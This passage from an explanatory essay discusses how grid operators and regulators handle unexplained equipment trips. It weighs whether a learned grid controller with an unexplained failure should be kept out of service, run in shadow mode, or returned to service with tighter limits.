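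The plant's owner, RWE, made repairs anyway. It adjusted the sensitivity of the measurement system, balanced the steam flows between two boilers and used spare pressure capacity. RWE was confident that a similar event would not trip the plant again. These changes could make the plant more tolerant of a sensor disagreement whatever its cause, but engineers who don't know the cause can't be sure that a test reproduces the original conditions.

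Britain later considered explicit rules for generators that disconnect during an ordinary network fault. Cornwall Insight, an energy consultancy, describes a proposal that would have cut a plant's permitted output to 50 percent if its owner had not fixed the problem within three months. An alternative called for a preliminary report within two hours and let owners who found no shortcoming certify their own compliance before reconnecting. Utility Week's *Ofgem codifies response to fault ride through failures* reports that the regulator approved a change to formalise the response.

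The argument for keeping a learned controller out of service is that nobody knows how likely it is to fail again until the cause is found. If a controller has failed once in five years, a standard 95 percent confidence range for its failure rate runs from about once in 200 years to slightly more than once a year. The same policy may also be running elsewhere.

Removing a controller also has risks. The grid may lose voltage support, or operators may have to take over tasks they can't do quickly enough by hand. A rule that kept equipment out of service until someone named a cause would also give owners a reason to name one too soon. Early diagnoses can be wrong, as Ørsted's first suspicion about Hornsea was. Investigators may never be able to explain some failures because the records no longer exist.

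Corrective action also depends on what remains unknown. If replay shows that a policy acts wrongly whenever two particular lines are out, engineers can block its commands in that condition even if they don't know why training produced the error. They can't do this when they are unable to reproduce the action, because they don't know which condition to block.

A controller with an unexplained failure should stay out of direct control if a tested fallback is available and a repeat of the failure could cause serious harm before an operator or an independent safety layer could stop it. Emergency load shedding will often meet both conditions, with conventional threshold relays as the fallback. Meanwhile, the owner can run the controller in shadow mode, which feeds it live data and logs its proposed actions without sending them to the equipment. This may capture the failure again with a complete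 record. If the fallback is more dangerous than the controller, the owner has a case for returning the controller to service with tighter limits on its actions, full logging and a date for reviewing the decision.
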